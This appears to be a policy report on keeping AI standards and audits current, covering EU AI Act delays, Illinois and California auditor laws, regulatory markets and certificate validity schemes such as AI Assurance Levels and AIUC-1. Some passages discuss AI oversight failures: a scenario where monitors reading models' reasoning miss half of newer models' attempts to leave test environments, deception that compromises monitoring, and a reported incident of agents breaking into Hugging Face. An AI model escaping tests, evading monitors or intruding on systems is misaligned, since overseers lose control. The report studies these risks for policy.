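The main objection to undated references is that they let private bodies write the law. Voters can't remove ISO committee members who weaken a safety rule, as they can legislators. Committee members might also weaken a test that their own products failed, and an undated reference would make the weaker test law just as it would a better one.

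One reply is that legislators chose the reference and can remove it, but someone in the legislature has to notice the new edition, understand it and find time for an amendment. Another is that under the European approach standards remain optional, and a company can always prove in some other way that it meets the law. That reduces the private body's power, but less than it seems, because a small company may have no affordable alternative to the standard and the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law.

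The objection is strongest when the regulated companies control the text. If a law cited the current recommendations of the Frontier Model Forum, its members could change their own legal duties by revising them. A full ISO standard is safer, because a draft fails if more than a quarter of the national votes are against it. But an American legislature might still ask why other countries should be able to change its law.

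Critics also say that undated references leave companies unsure what binds them. A developer might design its agent around one edition and discover while building it that another applies. Standards bodies often sell their texts, so the developer might have to buy the new edition to find out what the law requires. Under the American procedure, by contrast, before an edition becomes binding the agency must summarise it and explain how people can obtain it.

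A transition period and a public list of current editions would answer much of this complaint, because companies would know which text applies and when they must change. These measures would not help a company that can't afford the change, and the transition period would bring back some of the delay that the undated reference was meant to remove. A dated reference also gives companies less certainty than it appears to if they expect the agency to replace it but don't know when.

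Legislators could combine the two forms by letting a new edition take effect automatically after three months unless a named official objected. The AI Act already has a similar procedure for delegated acts, which take effect if nobody objects in time. An official would remain answerable for the new text, and an agency's inaction would no longer keep the old one in force. However, the official would need staff who could recognise a weakened test within three months, because an agency without such staff would approve almost everything by default.

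The case for automatic updating is also stronger for some parts of a standard than for others. A new way to detect leaked test questions rarely changes what society expects of a product, so a regulator loses little by accepting it automatically. Lowering the pass mark from 98% to 95% would allow more patients to miss their scans, so legislators have a much stronger reason to reserve that decision for someone accountable to the public.

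### When the law waits for the standards

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July. Companies that sell systems for uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment now have until 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union gave the lateness of standards as one of its main reasons for the change, although the Act had not formally made the start date depend on them. It also cited the late appointment of national authorities and delays in setting up conformity assessment.

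One argument for waiting is that companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing how. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants might spend a year building tests for "appropriate" accuracy, then find that the harmonised standard required different ones. Large developers can pay lawyers and engineers to manage this uncertainty, but a firm with ten employees might withdraw its product.

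Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only when harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the Act's technical requirements for such systems. EN 18286 covers quality management, which is not one of those requirements. With only that standard cited, no manufacturer could assess its own product if it contained high-risk AI, and more manufacturers would need outside assessors, who were in short supply.

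The law's duties still have meaning without a standard. A company can test whether its software rejects women more often than equally qualified men, keep logs, and give a person the power to overrule the software. Legislators could have started some of these duties on time and postponed only the parts that needed a common test or an outside assessor. They did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, as Mondaq (2026) points out, although nobody had requested standards for those. The comparison has limits, because a few large developers make the most advanced models, while thousands of firms may sell high-risk systems.

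The delay also exempts some systems for much longer than 16 months. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Later units are also exempt if the firm lawfully sold the first unit of the same type and model before that date. If the hiring firm launches its software in October 2027, it can still sell the unchanged product in 2035 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private employers' systems have no such deadline. Firms that update their AI often will lose the exemption sooner, which gives them a reason not to improve a system's design even when they should.

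Postponing the duties may also weaken the pressure to finish the standards. Companies send many of the experts who write them, and some of those companies gain when the duties start later. Nothing in the official explanations suggests that anyone slowed the drafts deliberately. Companies that prepared for August 2026 may also prepare less carefully for the next date, because they have learned that they could have saved money by waiting.

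The legislators set fixed new dates. They could instead have let the duties begin a set period after the Commission cited the last standard, which would have guaranteed companies time to adapt. But a single disputed draft could then have delayed the duties indefinitely, and its drafters would have controlled when they began. A fixed date keeps that decision with legislators, although they have shown that they are willing to change the date.

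The new date for hiring software leaves little room for another delay. If CEN and CENELEC publish the remaining standards at the end of December 2026 and the Commission takes three months to cite them, as it did with EN 18286, companies will have about eight months to adapt. Common specifications could be a fallback, but the Commission would have to start work on them well before it knew whether the standards would arrive. Even with every standard in place, the lack of assessors approved under the Act would delay companies that need a third-party assessment.

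## Who may audit, and how auditors' qualifications are kept current

Approved assessors are scarce partly because approval takes time. A certifier that wants recognition for a new kind of work must first show an accreditation body that its staff can do it, and the body keeps checking for as long as the recognition lasts. Illinois and California have written their own rules for AI auditors instead of relying on this system. Some companies will choose auditors before either state's rules apply. The signatories of the White House accord promised to hire an auditor by the end of December 2026, according to a government statement relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

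### How accreditation works

In the invented hospital case, the certifier gained recognition for the new edition of the booking standard nine months after it came out. Part of that time went on training staff. The rest went on a procedure that follows ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies:

1. The certifier applies. It names the standard it wants to certify against and sends in its procedures, its staff's qualifications and its safeguards against conflicts of interest.
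2. Assessors from the accreditation body read these documents, visit the certifier's office and check a sample of files to see whether staff follow the procedures.
3. The assessors accompany one of the certifier's auditors to a client and watch her work. In this *witnessed assessment* they can see whether she asks for the agent's log and whether she understands it.
4. People who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit the certifier, and for which activities. The list of activities is the accreditation's scope.

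The accreditation body must fully reassess the certifier at least every five years. Between reassessments it carries out *surveillance*, assessing a sample of the certifier's work at least every two years, or sooner if someone complains. If the certifier falls short, the body can suspend the accreditation, withdraw it or reduce its scope. Reducing the scope is useful when a single method has failed, because the certifier can continue its other work.

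In the two years between visits, an auditor could learn a test as short-lived as FrontierMath Tier 4 and keep using it after it had stopped being informative. Witnessed assessments also depend on assessors who know the subject. If they understand agents' logs no better than the auditor does, they can confirm that she followed her procedure, but they can't tell whether the procedure would catch a cancelled scan. They also can't watch an audit until a client agrees to have one, usually from a certifier not yet accredited for it.

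ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adapts this system to bodies that certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001. These certifiers already had to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, which cover impartiality, competence and complaints. The newer standard adds what auditors and the people who review their findings need to know about AI, and how certifiers should calculate the length of an audit. Without a rule on length, a certifier could win customers by offering shorter audits than more careful competitors.

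These additions might help to distinguish between the two firms that both held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, even though one tested its agent with the tools switched off. An auditor who knows how agents work is more likely to ask about tools, but she still doesn't test the agent herself. A laboratory that tests agents would normally seek accreditation under another standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which requires it to validate any test method it develops. ISO's regular review of ISO/IEC 42006 is due by 2030. Until then, certifiers must keep their auditors' knowledge current under the standard's fairly general wording, and accreditation bodies must judge whether they have.

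### Three state laws

Illinois requires audits but sets few conditions for auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law, which includes following their own published safety plans. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the Illinois terms. Auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and developers must give them all the material they reasonably need. The auditor's report must describe the method, the information reviewed, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

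The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, and may not share a financial interest with the developer. James and Chase Malackowski point out in The Korea Times that these are the only qualification requirements. There is no licence, registry or disciplinary board. The Malackowskis would like to see a formal profession, and they run an AI assurance company that could profit from one.

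The Malackowskis also doubt that anyone fits the role well today. Large accounting firms can check an organisation against written controls but have to add expertise in advanced models. Specialist evaluators have that expertise but mostly test models, and many have research relationships with the companies they would examine. The Malackowskis treat such relationships as forbidden by the law, which may overstate the problem, since a research relationship need not be financial. The Illinois authorities may have to decide whether free access to models, which METR receives, is a financial interest.

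California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in the state without registering, according to Mondaq. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Applicants list their qualifications and services and submit a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, such as those of ISO and NIST. Auditors may not audit their own earlier work or assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years and describe the audit's limitations in each one.

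A buyer can learn from registration who the auditor is and what she claims to do, but not whether her methods work. For example, certified public accountants in good standing count as meeting certain independence and reporting requirements because their own board already enforces similar rules. Their good standing is reasonable evidence that they are independent, but not that they can read an agent's log.

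SB 813, reproduced as enacted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), adds the voluntary title of *independent verification organisation* (IVO) for auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency can grant it to auditors that have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Under section 8898.1(a), applicants submit the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they propose to use, so the law itself specifies no test that could go out of date.

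Section 8898.1(f) requires the agency to review its requirements and criteria "regularly" and revise them to reflect new technology, widely recognised standards and emerging best practices. The June version of the bill required this "at least annually", which would have been easier to enforce. Each IVO must also send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report that summarises its standards and methods and lists any changes to the information in its application. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation.

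| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Who may audit? | Anyone competent who shares no financial interest with the developer | Anyone on the register | Only designated auditors may act as IVOs |
| Who sees the method beforehand? | The developer, when it hires the auditor | The agency receives an operating procedure | The agency receives the proposed methods |
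| How do the rules stay current? | The law refers to accepted standards and best practices without a date | Auditors report material changes within 90 days | The agency reviews its criteria, and IVOs report yearly |

Section 8898.4 of SB 813 leaves companies free to develop and use AI without an audit, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that California made audits compulsory. The law does give companies a reason to buy one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's use of a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. The text doesn't explain how a standard becomes "identified" or which edition counts, so a court might give weight to an audit that used an outdated edition.

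The agency originally had until 1 January 2028 to write its procedures for IVOs, but Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September 2026, moved the deadline up to 1 May 2027. The deadline for the register is less certain. Mondaq gives 1 May 2027 in its description of AB 1405 and 1 December 2027 in its closing list of dates. December seems more likely because the list has separate entries for the register and the May deadline, but only the wording of the order can confirm this.

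Congress might combine compulsory audits with licensing. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would require large developers to hire an IVO twice a year. A federal centre would license IVOs and could suspend or revoke their licences.

### What the November report proposes

In his order, Newsom also asked for recommendations on stronger rules. The Government Operations Agency prepared them with outside experts in an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Newsom presented the report in Washington on 18 November (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*). The recommendations would become law only if the Legislature passed them.

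The report's proposal would turn the voluntary title into a licence. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or technical expertise.

It also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, so that developers no longer choose who examines them. The state could consider the idea and still reject it.

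A third recommendation is that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, which auditors would apply and which would refer to national and international standards. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that independent testing would be compulsory during training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. This design is also layered, but private bodies would write the test procedures, the part that changes quickly.

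The compulsory standards would fill a gap that legislators left in SB 813. The bill had provided for a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. On 24 August, legislators removed the commission and the state's duty to write minimum and advanced safety standards. Under the final law, the state will judge auditors without first setting safety standards for the systems they audit.

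### The argument for regulatory markets

One of the four outside experts behind the November report was Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. In 2023 she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed *regulatory markets*, in which private bodies compete to provide oversight under government licence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments can decide what outcomes they want from AI developers, but they lack the expertise and speed to keep technical methods current.
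2. A government can license private bodies, judge them by whether they achieve those outcomes, and withdraw the licence if they don't.
3. Developers choose among the licensed bodies, so the bodies compete for their business.
4. The bodies compete by finding better and cheaper ways to achieve the outcomes.
5. Methods therefore improve faster than they would if a government or standards committee wrote them.

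Licensed auditors can shorten revision lag because they can start using a better test when they learn of it, without waiting for a committee to draft it or a law to cite it. In the simple model of ageing tests, if a test lasts 14 months, a two-month delay and a replacement every year would be just fast enough to keep it useful for the whole time it is in force. An auditor with a good research team might manage that pace, which standards committees rarely can.

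#### Can governments judge auditors by outcomes?

The second premise is hard to satisfy for the harms that worry legislators most. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single event could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Such events are rare, so an auditor's record is weak evidence of its quality.

A government that judged auditors by their clients' incidents could punish a careful auditor instead of a careless one. Suppose a careful auditor's clients each have a 1% chance of a serious incident in a year, and a careless auditor's clients each have a 3% chance. Each auditor has ten clients, and the incidents are independent. After three years, the careless auditor has a 40% chance of a clean record (0.97^30), and the careful one has a 26% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.99^30). There is therefore about a 10% chance that only the careful auditor has an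 incident on its record.

Regulators could count smaller incidents and near misses, which are more common. The November report recommends wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, which would help. Regulators could also examine an auditor's staff and methods directly, as accreditation bodies do. But that requires someone in government to understand the methods, and the first premise was that governments can't keep up with them.

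The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, makes a related objection to SB 813. In a letter of 25 August, it called state designation premature, arguing that AI auditing is still developing and that methods differ with the system, the risk and the purpose of the audit. If the state designates auditors now, their methods may gain an official standing that the evidence doesn't justify. The law has applicants propose methods but gives the agency no criteria for judging whether those methods are sound. It doesn't require applicants to have independent validation, accreditation or a record of similar work.

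Independent researchers share some of this doubt about the science. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers can't yet effectively evaluate even the simplest form of AI, and that results become less accurate as systems grow more complex. According to other guidelines for policymakers, a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. Few auditors will have experts in all these fields, so a single designation for "AI risks" could cover work that an IVO is not competent to do.

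SB 813 lets the state designate several auditors with different methods, so buyers and researchers could compare them. The agency must also review the criteria, which gives it a way to correct early mistakes. Neither protection is guaranteed to work. For example, if the first three auditors all used the same popular benchmark, later applicants would have an incentive to propose it too, because the agency had already accepted it.

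The Alliance wants legislators to decide which uses of AI need outside verification before they regulate the verifiers. California has tried that order in several earlier bills that would have required audits, but legislators removed the requirement, the governor vetoed the bill, or the bill remained unfinished. Other trade groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, argued that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards and credentials. If legislators accepted both objections, they could neither require audits before there were qualified auditors nor define who is qualified before they required audits.

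Waiting also carries risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should carry out its law on advanced AI, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which responding too early can entrench ineffective policy and responding too late leaves society exposed. These replies do not refute the Alliance's best point. The agency should say how it will judge a method before it gives an auditor the title, for example by checking whether an independent group has obtained similar results with it.

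The Alliance would prefer California to build on international accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006 already makes this possible for audits of organisations' management systems. The standard doesn't cover tests of a model's dangerous abilities, so accreditation bodies would need agreed requirements for those tests before they could accredit anyone to run them.

#### Will auditors compete to be strict?

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl disputes the fourth premise by comparing IVOs to credit rating agencies. Scholl writes that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid the agencies to rate them. An agency that refused to give the top rating could lose the business to a more lenient competitor. The agencies had government certification, as IVOs would. But strict agencies lost customers immediately, while penalties for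 bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten the agencies' survival.

Scholl expects AI auditors to do the legal minimum quickly and cheaply for the same reason, and thinks the incentives may be even worse. The banks didn't want to lose money on the loans, but a company that buys an AI system may not lose money if the system harms somebody else. It might also regard a lenient audit as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features. Accounting firms do sometimes lose customers when a failure damages their reputation, as Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, did. But governments have avoided destroying other large accounting firms because so few are left, and the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000.

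The comparison has limits because a bad loan can take years to fail, whereas an unsafe agent may cause trouble soon after an audit. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the public knew within days. Quick discovery makes it easier to connect a failure with the auditor who missed it. That connection is harder to make when dangers take longer to appear or developers can keep incidents inside the company.

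There is more direct evidence that AI evaluators feel some pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had told her they were careful because they wanted to be let back in. Neither account shows that anyone changed a finding. The pressure on METR probably comes from its need for access, since it doesn't charge developers.

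Under SB 813, an IVO may accept a reasonable market fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The IVO must also reach its conclusions free from the company's control. An auditor that reports a serious fault will therefore still get paid, though the company may not hire it again.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Evaluators' future fees would then no longer depend on their findings, but developers could still withhold access from an evaluator they disliked. In a September letter addressing that problem, more than 200 researchers and evaluators asked AI companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, and to leave full editorial control with the evaluators. If three groups examine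 the same model and one finds nothing, the other two reports will show what it missed.

Assigning auditors, as the November report suggests, would break both links if the law also guaranteed access. Scholl replies that random assignment would end the competition that regulatory markets rely on. If every auditor gets the same share of work whatever it does, none has a commercial reason to develop a better test.

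The state could also give more work to auditors who perform better, instead of assigning audits at random. For example, it could ask developers to build models with planted faults, send them to each auditor without saying which were faulty, and see who found the most. Auditors would then compete to satisfy the state instead of the developer. This would cost money and require officials who could tell a realistic fault from an artificial one. Auditors might also train for the planted faults, much as developers can train for a benchmark. Still, it would give the fourth premise some support, which it lacks when developers choose and pay their own auditors.

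Supporters of SB 813 at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, described the original proposal as a system in which the state would set desired outcomes and independent experts would verify them. The law includes neither part in full, because the August amendments removed the state's standards and developers don't have to hire an IVO. They can choose an auditor, choose none, or use audits they already have if these satisfy substantially similar requirements. Mondaq suggests that work done under ISO/IEC 42001 might qualify after a comparison of the requirements. This market gives auditors a stronger reason to make their audits cheap than to make their tests harder.

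### When an approved method fails

Suppose California designates an auditor in January 2028. SB 813 doesn't set a term for designations, so assume the agency has chosen three years. The auditor checks whether a developer can detect models that try to leave their test environment. The auditor's software reads the models' written reasoning and flags signs that they plan to leave. The agency saw this method in the auditor's application.

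In July 2029, researchers show that the software misses half of the attempts by the newest models. This failure is plausible, since OpenAI has already reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The auditor has not been dishonest, and the method worked on 2027 models.

Under SB 813, the auditor could switch to a better method at once, because the law doesn't require it to ask first. It would have to mention the change in its next yearly report, which might not be due until January 2030. If the auditor kept the old method, the agency would have to decide whether it had grounds to act against the auditor. The law lists six matters that the suspension procedures must consider, including failure to follow appropriate standards, conflicts of interest and conduct that casts doubt on competence, but a method that stops working isn't one of them. The auditor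 could reasonably argue that it was still using exactly what the agency had accepted, and the agency could reasonably reply that a competent auditor would have stopped.

The agency could also revise its criteria under section 8898.1(f), but the law sets no deadline for doing so and doesn't specify whether new criteria apply to existing IVOs or only to new applicants.

AB 1405 gives the state fewer ways to respond. The state would register auditors without approving their methods, so it would have no approval to withdraw. An auditor would have to update its entry within 90 days if the published information became materially inaccurate, and its reports would have to describe the limits of each audit. It might comply by including the software's failures among those limits while continuing to use the software, but it would risk removal from the register if it knowingly left them out.

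In Illinois, the duty to follow best practices would change as soon as experts agreed that the software was unreliable, without any action by the state. The auditor could replace the software the same day, but no licensing body would check whether it did. The Attorney General could see the auditor's method in the full report, but might not read it until after the next yearly audit. Meanwhile, the developer would have a favourable finding and little reason to look for a stricter auditor.

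An accreditation body could remove only this activity from the auditor's scope, but unless someone complained, it might not look at the method until its next visit. Under the November report's proposals, the state could revoke a licence for lost expertise. It could also see the auditor's unredacted findings, which might reveal the problem sooner. But full revocation would be a harsh response to a single outdated method. If California had only four licensed auditors, regulators might also hesitate to lose one, as governments have with large accounting firms.

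| Design | Can the auditor change its method at once? | Can anyone make it stop using the old one? |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Usually only after validating the new method | Yes, by reducing its scope |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Only indirectly, through enforcement of the audit duty |
| AB 1405 | Yes, but it may have to update its entry | Only if it breaks a registration or reporting rule |
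| SB 813 | Yes, on the law's wording | Perhaps, depending on the procedures the agency writes |
| November report | The report leaves this to later legislation | Yes, by revoking the licence |
| Regulatory market | Yes | Yes, by withdrawing the licence; customers may also leave |

A competitor would probably be the first to publicise the failure, which is an advantage of having several auditors. Whether the publicity changed anything would depend on who chose the auditor. A state that assigned the work could give the next audit to the competitor, while a developer paying for a clean report might keep the same auditor.

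California can still fix most of this without a new law. SB 813 lists six matters that the suspension procedures must cover, and the agency may add others. The agency could require an IVO to report evidence against its method within 30 days, and suspend the use of that method without suspending the auditor. It could let the IVO use a replacement provisionally while experts check it. It should probably also promise not to punish an auditor for reporting such evidence, since an auditor that expects to lose its designation will be tempted to keep defending the old software. The executive order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to decide.

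## When a certificate or audit finding stops being valid

If California's agency suspended an auditor's method, companies would still hold every report the auditor had written using it, and hospitals and insurers would have to decide whether to keep relying on those reports. They face the same decision when the method is sound but the company has changed the product since the audit.

A certificate's *validity period* is how long it lasts unless the certifier ends it sooner. For ISO/IEC 42001, this is normally three years. At least once a year during that period, the certifier carries out a *surveillance audit*, a shorter examination of whether the organisation still meets a sample of the requirements. If the organisation falls short, the certifier can suspend the certificate, narrow its scope, or end it early (*withdrawal*).

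A *material change* is a change to a system or organisation so large that people can no longer rely on an earlier audit finding. AACI, for example, certifies healthcare organisations for three years at a time. Under its *Changes that affect the certificate*, an organisation must report any change that could affect its certificate, and AACI then reviews the nature and impact of the change. This process depends on the organisation recognising which changes matter and being willing to report them.

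### Changed systems and changed methods

Suppose the company that makes the hospital's booking agent adds a tool for cancelling scans. The system has changed, so the certifier has to examine the tool. Only this company's certificate is in doubt, and the company is the first to know about the change.

Now suppose the agent stays the same, but researchers show that counting correct bookings misses cancelled scans. The agent's 98% score is still accurate, but it is weaker evidence that patients are safe. Every certificate that relies on the same test is now in doubt. The company has no change to report and little reason to look for the research, so the certifier or standards body has to follow the research and warn certificate holders.

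Rules for AI assessments deal mostly with changes to the assessed system. The UMass Chan AI Assurance Lab, a university group that assesses clinical AI, says a reassessment may be triggered by events such as a new model version, a material change to instructions or a change to the sources a system searches. After a company fixes a fault, the lab decides whether a limited or a full reassessment is needed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tell auditors to confirm that independent audits take place at least once a year and cover material changes. If audits took place only once a year, a change made just after one could go unaudited for almost twelve months.

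### AI Assurance Levels

How long a finding stays reliable also depends on how much the auditor saw. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models. At higher levels, auditors see more, spend longer on the audit and accept fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
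|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system from the outside, some internal documents, key staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internals, samples of training logs, incident records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
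| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, and internal communications about safety and security | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible at the time of writing, but Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if developers and funders soon began investing heavily.

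Nobody monitors for changes after an AAL-1 audit. According to the paper, its conclusions have a "short half-life" and provide little information about the company beyond the one system. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they tested is the one customers use. At AAL-3, auditors monitor the company continuously, and its certificates are downgraded automatically when a material change occurs.

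The cheapest audit can therefore become expensive for a company that changes its models often. A developer that released four major models in a year and bought an AAL-1 audit for each would pay between $1.2 million and $2.4 million. That is more than the starting price of an AAL-2 audit, which can cover several systems and the company's practices. But an AAL-2 audit could cost far more than its starting price, and the developer would have to reveal much more about its business.

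Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work or influence if developers adopted the scheme. The paper notes that not every author endorses every claim.

### Certificates with conditions

The same proposal sets different audit intervals for different claims. A company's governance, safety culture and security change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor the things that change fastest, such as the model's behaviour, its settings and how people use it.

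Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. It would also define which changes require a new evaluation. Companies would warn their auditors of planned changes and keep their records of the conditions up to date. If a condition no longer held, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. For the booking agent, a condition might be that the agent can read the scanner calendar but not delete entries. The company would then know, before adding the cancellation tool, that it needed a review.

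Conditions work well for facts that are either true or false, such as which tools an agent has, but are harder to write for changes of degree. Brundage and colleagues say experts have not agreed on how large a change, for example in a model's capabilities, should trigger re-certification. Financial auditors have thresholds for the size of error that matters, but AI auditors have no equivalent. AI systems also change more often than most regulated products, and their behaviour can shift gradually without any single change that looks important.

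In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs a certification scheme for AI agents, submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response treats a change as material if it could reasonably alter the risk of an AI use, the effectiveness of a safeguard, the limits within which the system may operate, or an earlier audit conclusion. It lists new models, instructions, data, tools and permissions as possible triggers, along with incidents and newly discovered capabilities.

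This definition helps an auditor decide where to look, but it doesn't set a limit on how much can change before a new audit is needed. Almost any update to an agent touches something on the list. Requiring an audit for every edit to the agent's instructions would keep the company under audit all year, but if the company could dismiss edits as minor, it could gradually turn the agent into a different product. One safeguard would be to compare each new version with the one the auditor examined, rather than with the previous version. Ten small edits would then count as one large change if together they altered what the agent did.

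A numerical trigger needs a test large enough to distinguish a real fall in accuracy from chance, even if it seems more objective. Suppose a certificate lapses if the booking agent's score falls by at least one percentage point on a new set of 500 letters. An agent that truly gets 98% of bookings right will average ten errors per test, with some variation by chance. If the errors are independent, two tests of the unchanged agent will show a fall of a point or more about 15% of the time. If an update really lowers its accuracy to 97%, the certificate will lapse only about half the time. A test with 10,000 letters would almost eliminate the false alarms, but it would still miss about half of the falls of exactly one point, because the trigger is set at that size. Even a very large test of booking accuracy would not reveal that the agent had started to cancel other patients' scans.

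Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Act's exemption for older high-risk systems ends with a substantial modification. A company with an exempt system therefore has a reason to describe its changes as small.

### Quarterly tests and the insurance model

Regular re-testing avoids some of these arguments, because nobody has to decide whether a change is material before the next test. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a schedule for companies that insure AI agents. An auditor first examines a company's technical safeguards, procedures and legal policies. Testers then repeat performance tests and simulated attacks frequently, for example every quarter, using the latest methods. The auditor repeats the full audit every year. The standard changes about as often as the tests are repeated, to include new research and newly discovered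 attacks.

The company would get time to fix faults between two audit rounds. If it failed to fix them, the insurer could raise its premium or refuse to renew its policy. These consequences are milder than withdrawal and easier to scale to the fault, so an insurer might be quicker to use them.

AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, launched in 2025, already follows much of this plan. It covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, and AIUC revises it every quarter. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a company that sells a customer service agent, says certification takes roughly four to ten weeks. The certificate is valid for 12 months if technical tests take place at least every three months. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, the tests use more than 5,000 scenarios in which someone tries to make the agent misbehave.

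Because the tests use current methods, they can reveal problems with either the agent or earlier ways of judging it. On the simple model of ageing tests, even a test that stayed useful for only six months would be informative throughout its use if it took effect within three months and AIUC replaced it three months later. But if an agent passes in January and fails in April, the results alone don't show whether the agent has become worse or the test has become harder. A tester could find out by also running the April test on the January version, if the company had kept a copy.

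Frequent revision also suits a detailed standard better than a general one. Trout and colleagues compare how four standards and frameworks treat hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against sources, and makes certification depend on test results. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations, so a better filter gives ISO no reason to revise it. Trout and colleagues admit that AIUC-1's extra detail means companies have to follow "something of a moving target".

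Buyers also have to keep track of revisions to AIUC-1. A certificate issued in January could be based on a version of the standard that AIUC has revised three times by December. AIUC recommends that an assurance record give the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, any unresolved findings and the events that require a reassessment. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should ask for the results of the latest quarterly test.

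#### Who gains from the scheme

AIUC has an interest in almost every step of certification. As Zeltser explains, it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that certification makes available. A company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and which agent to submit. It could have a simple agent certified and let customers assume the certificate also covers a more powerful one.

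AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused harm. How far this is true depends on who pays the claims. If another insurer paid most of them, that insurer would bear most of the immediate loss, though AIUC might lose future business after a bad year.

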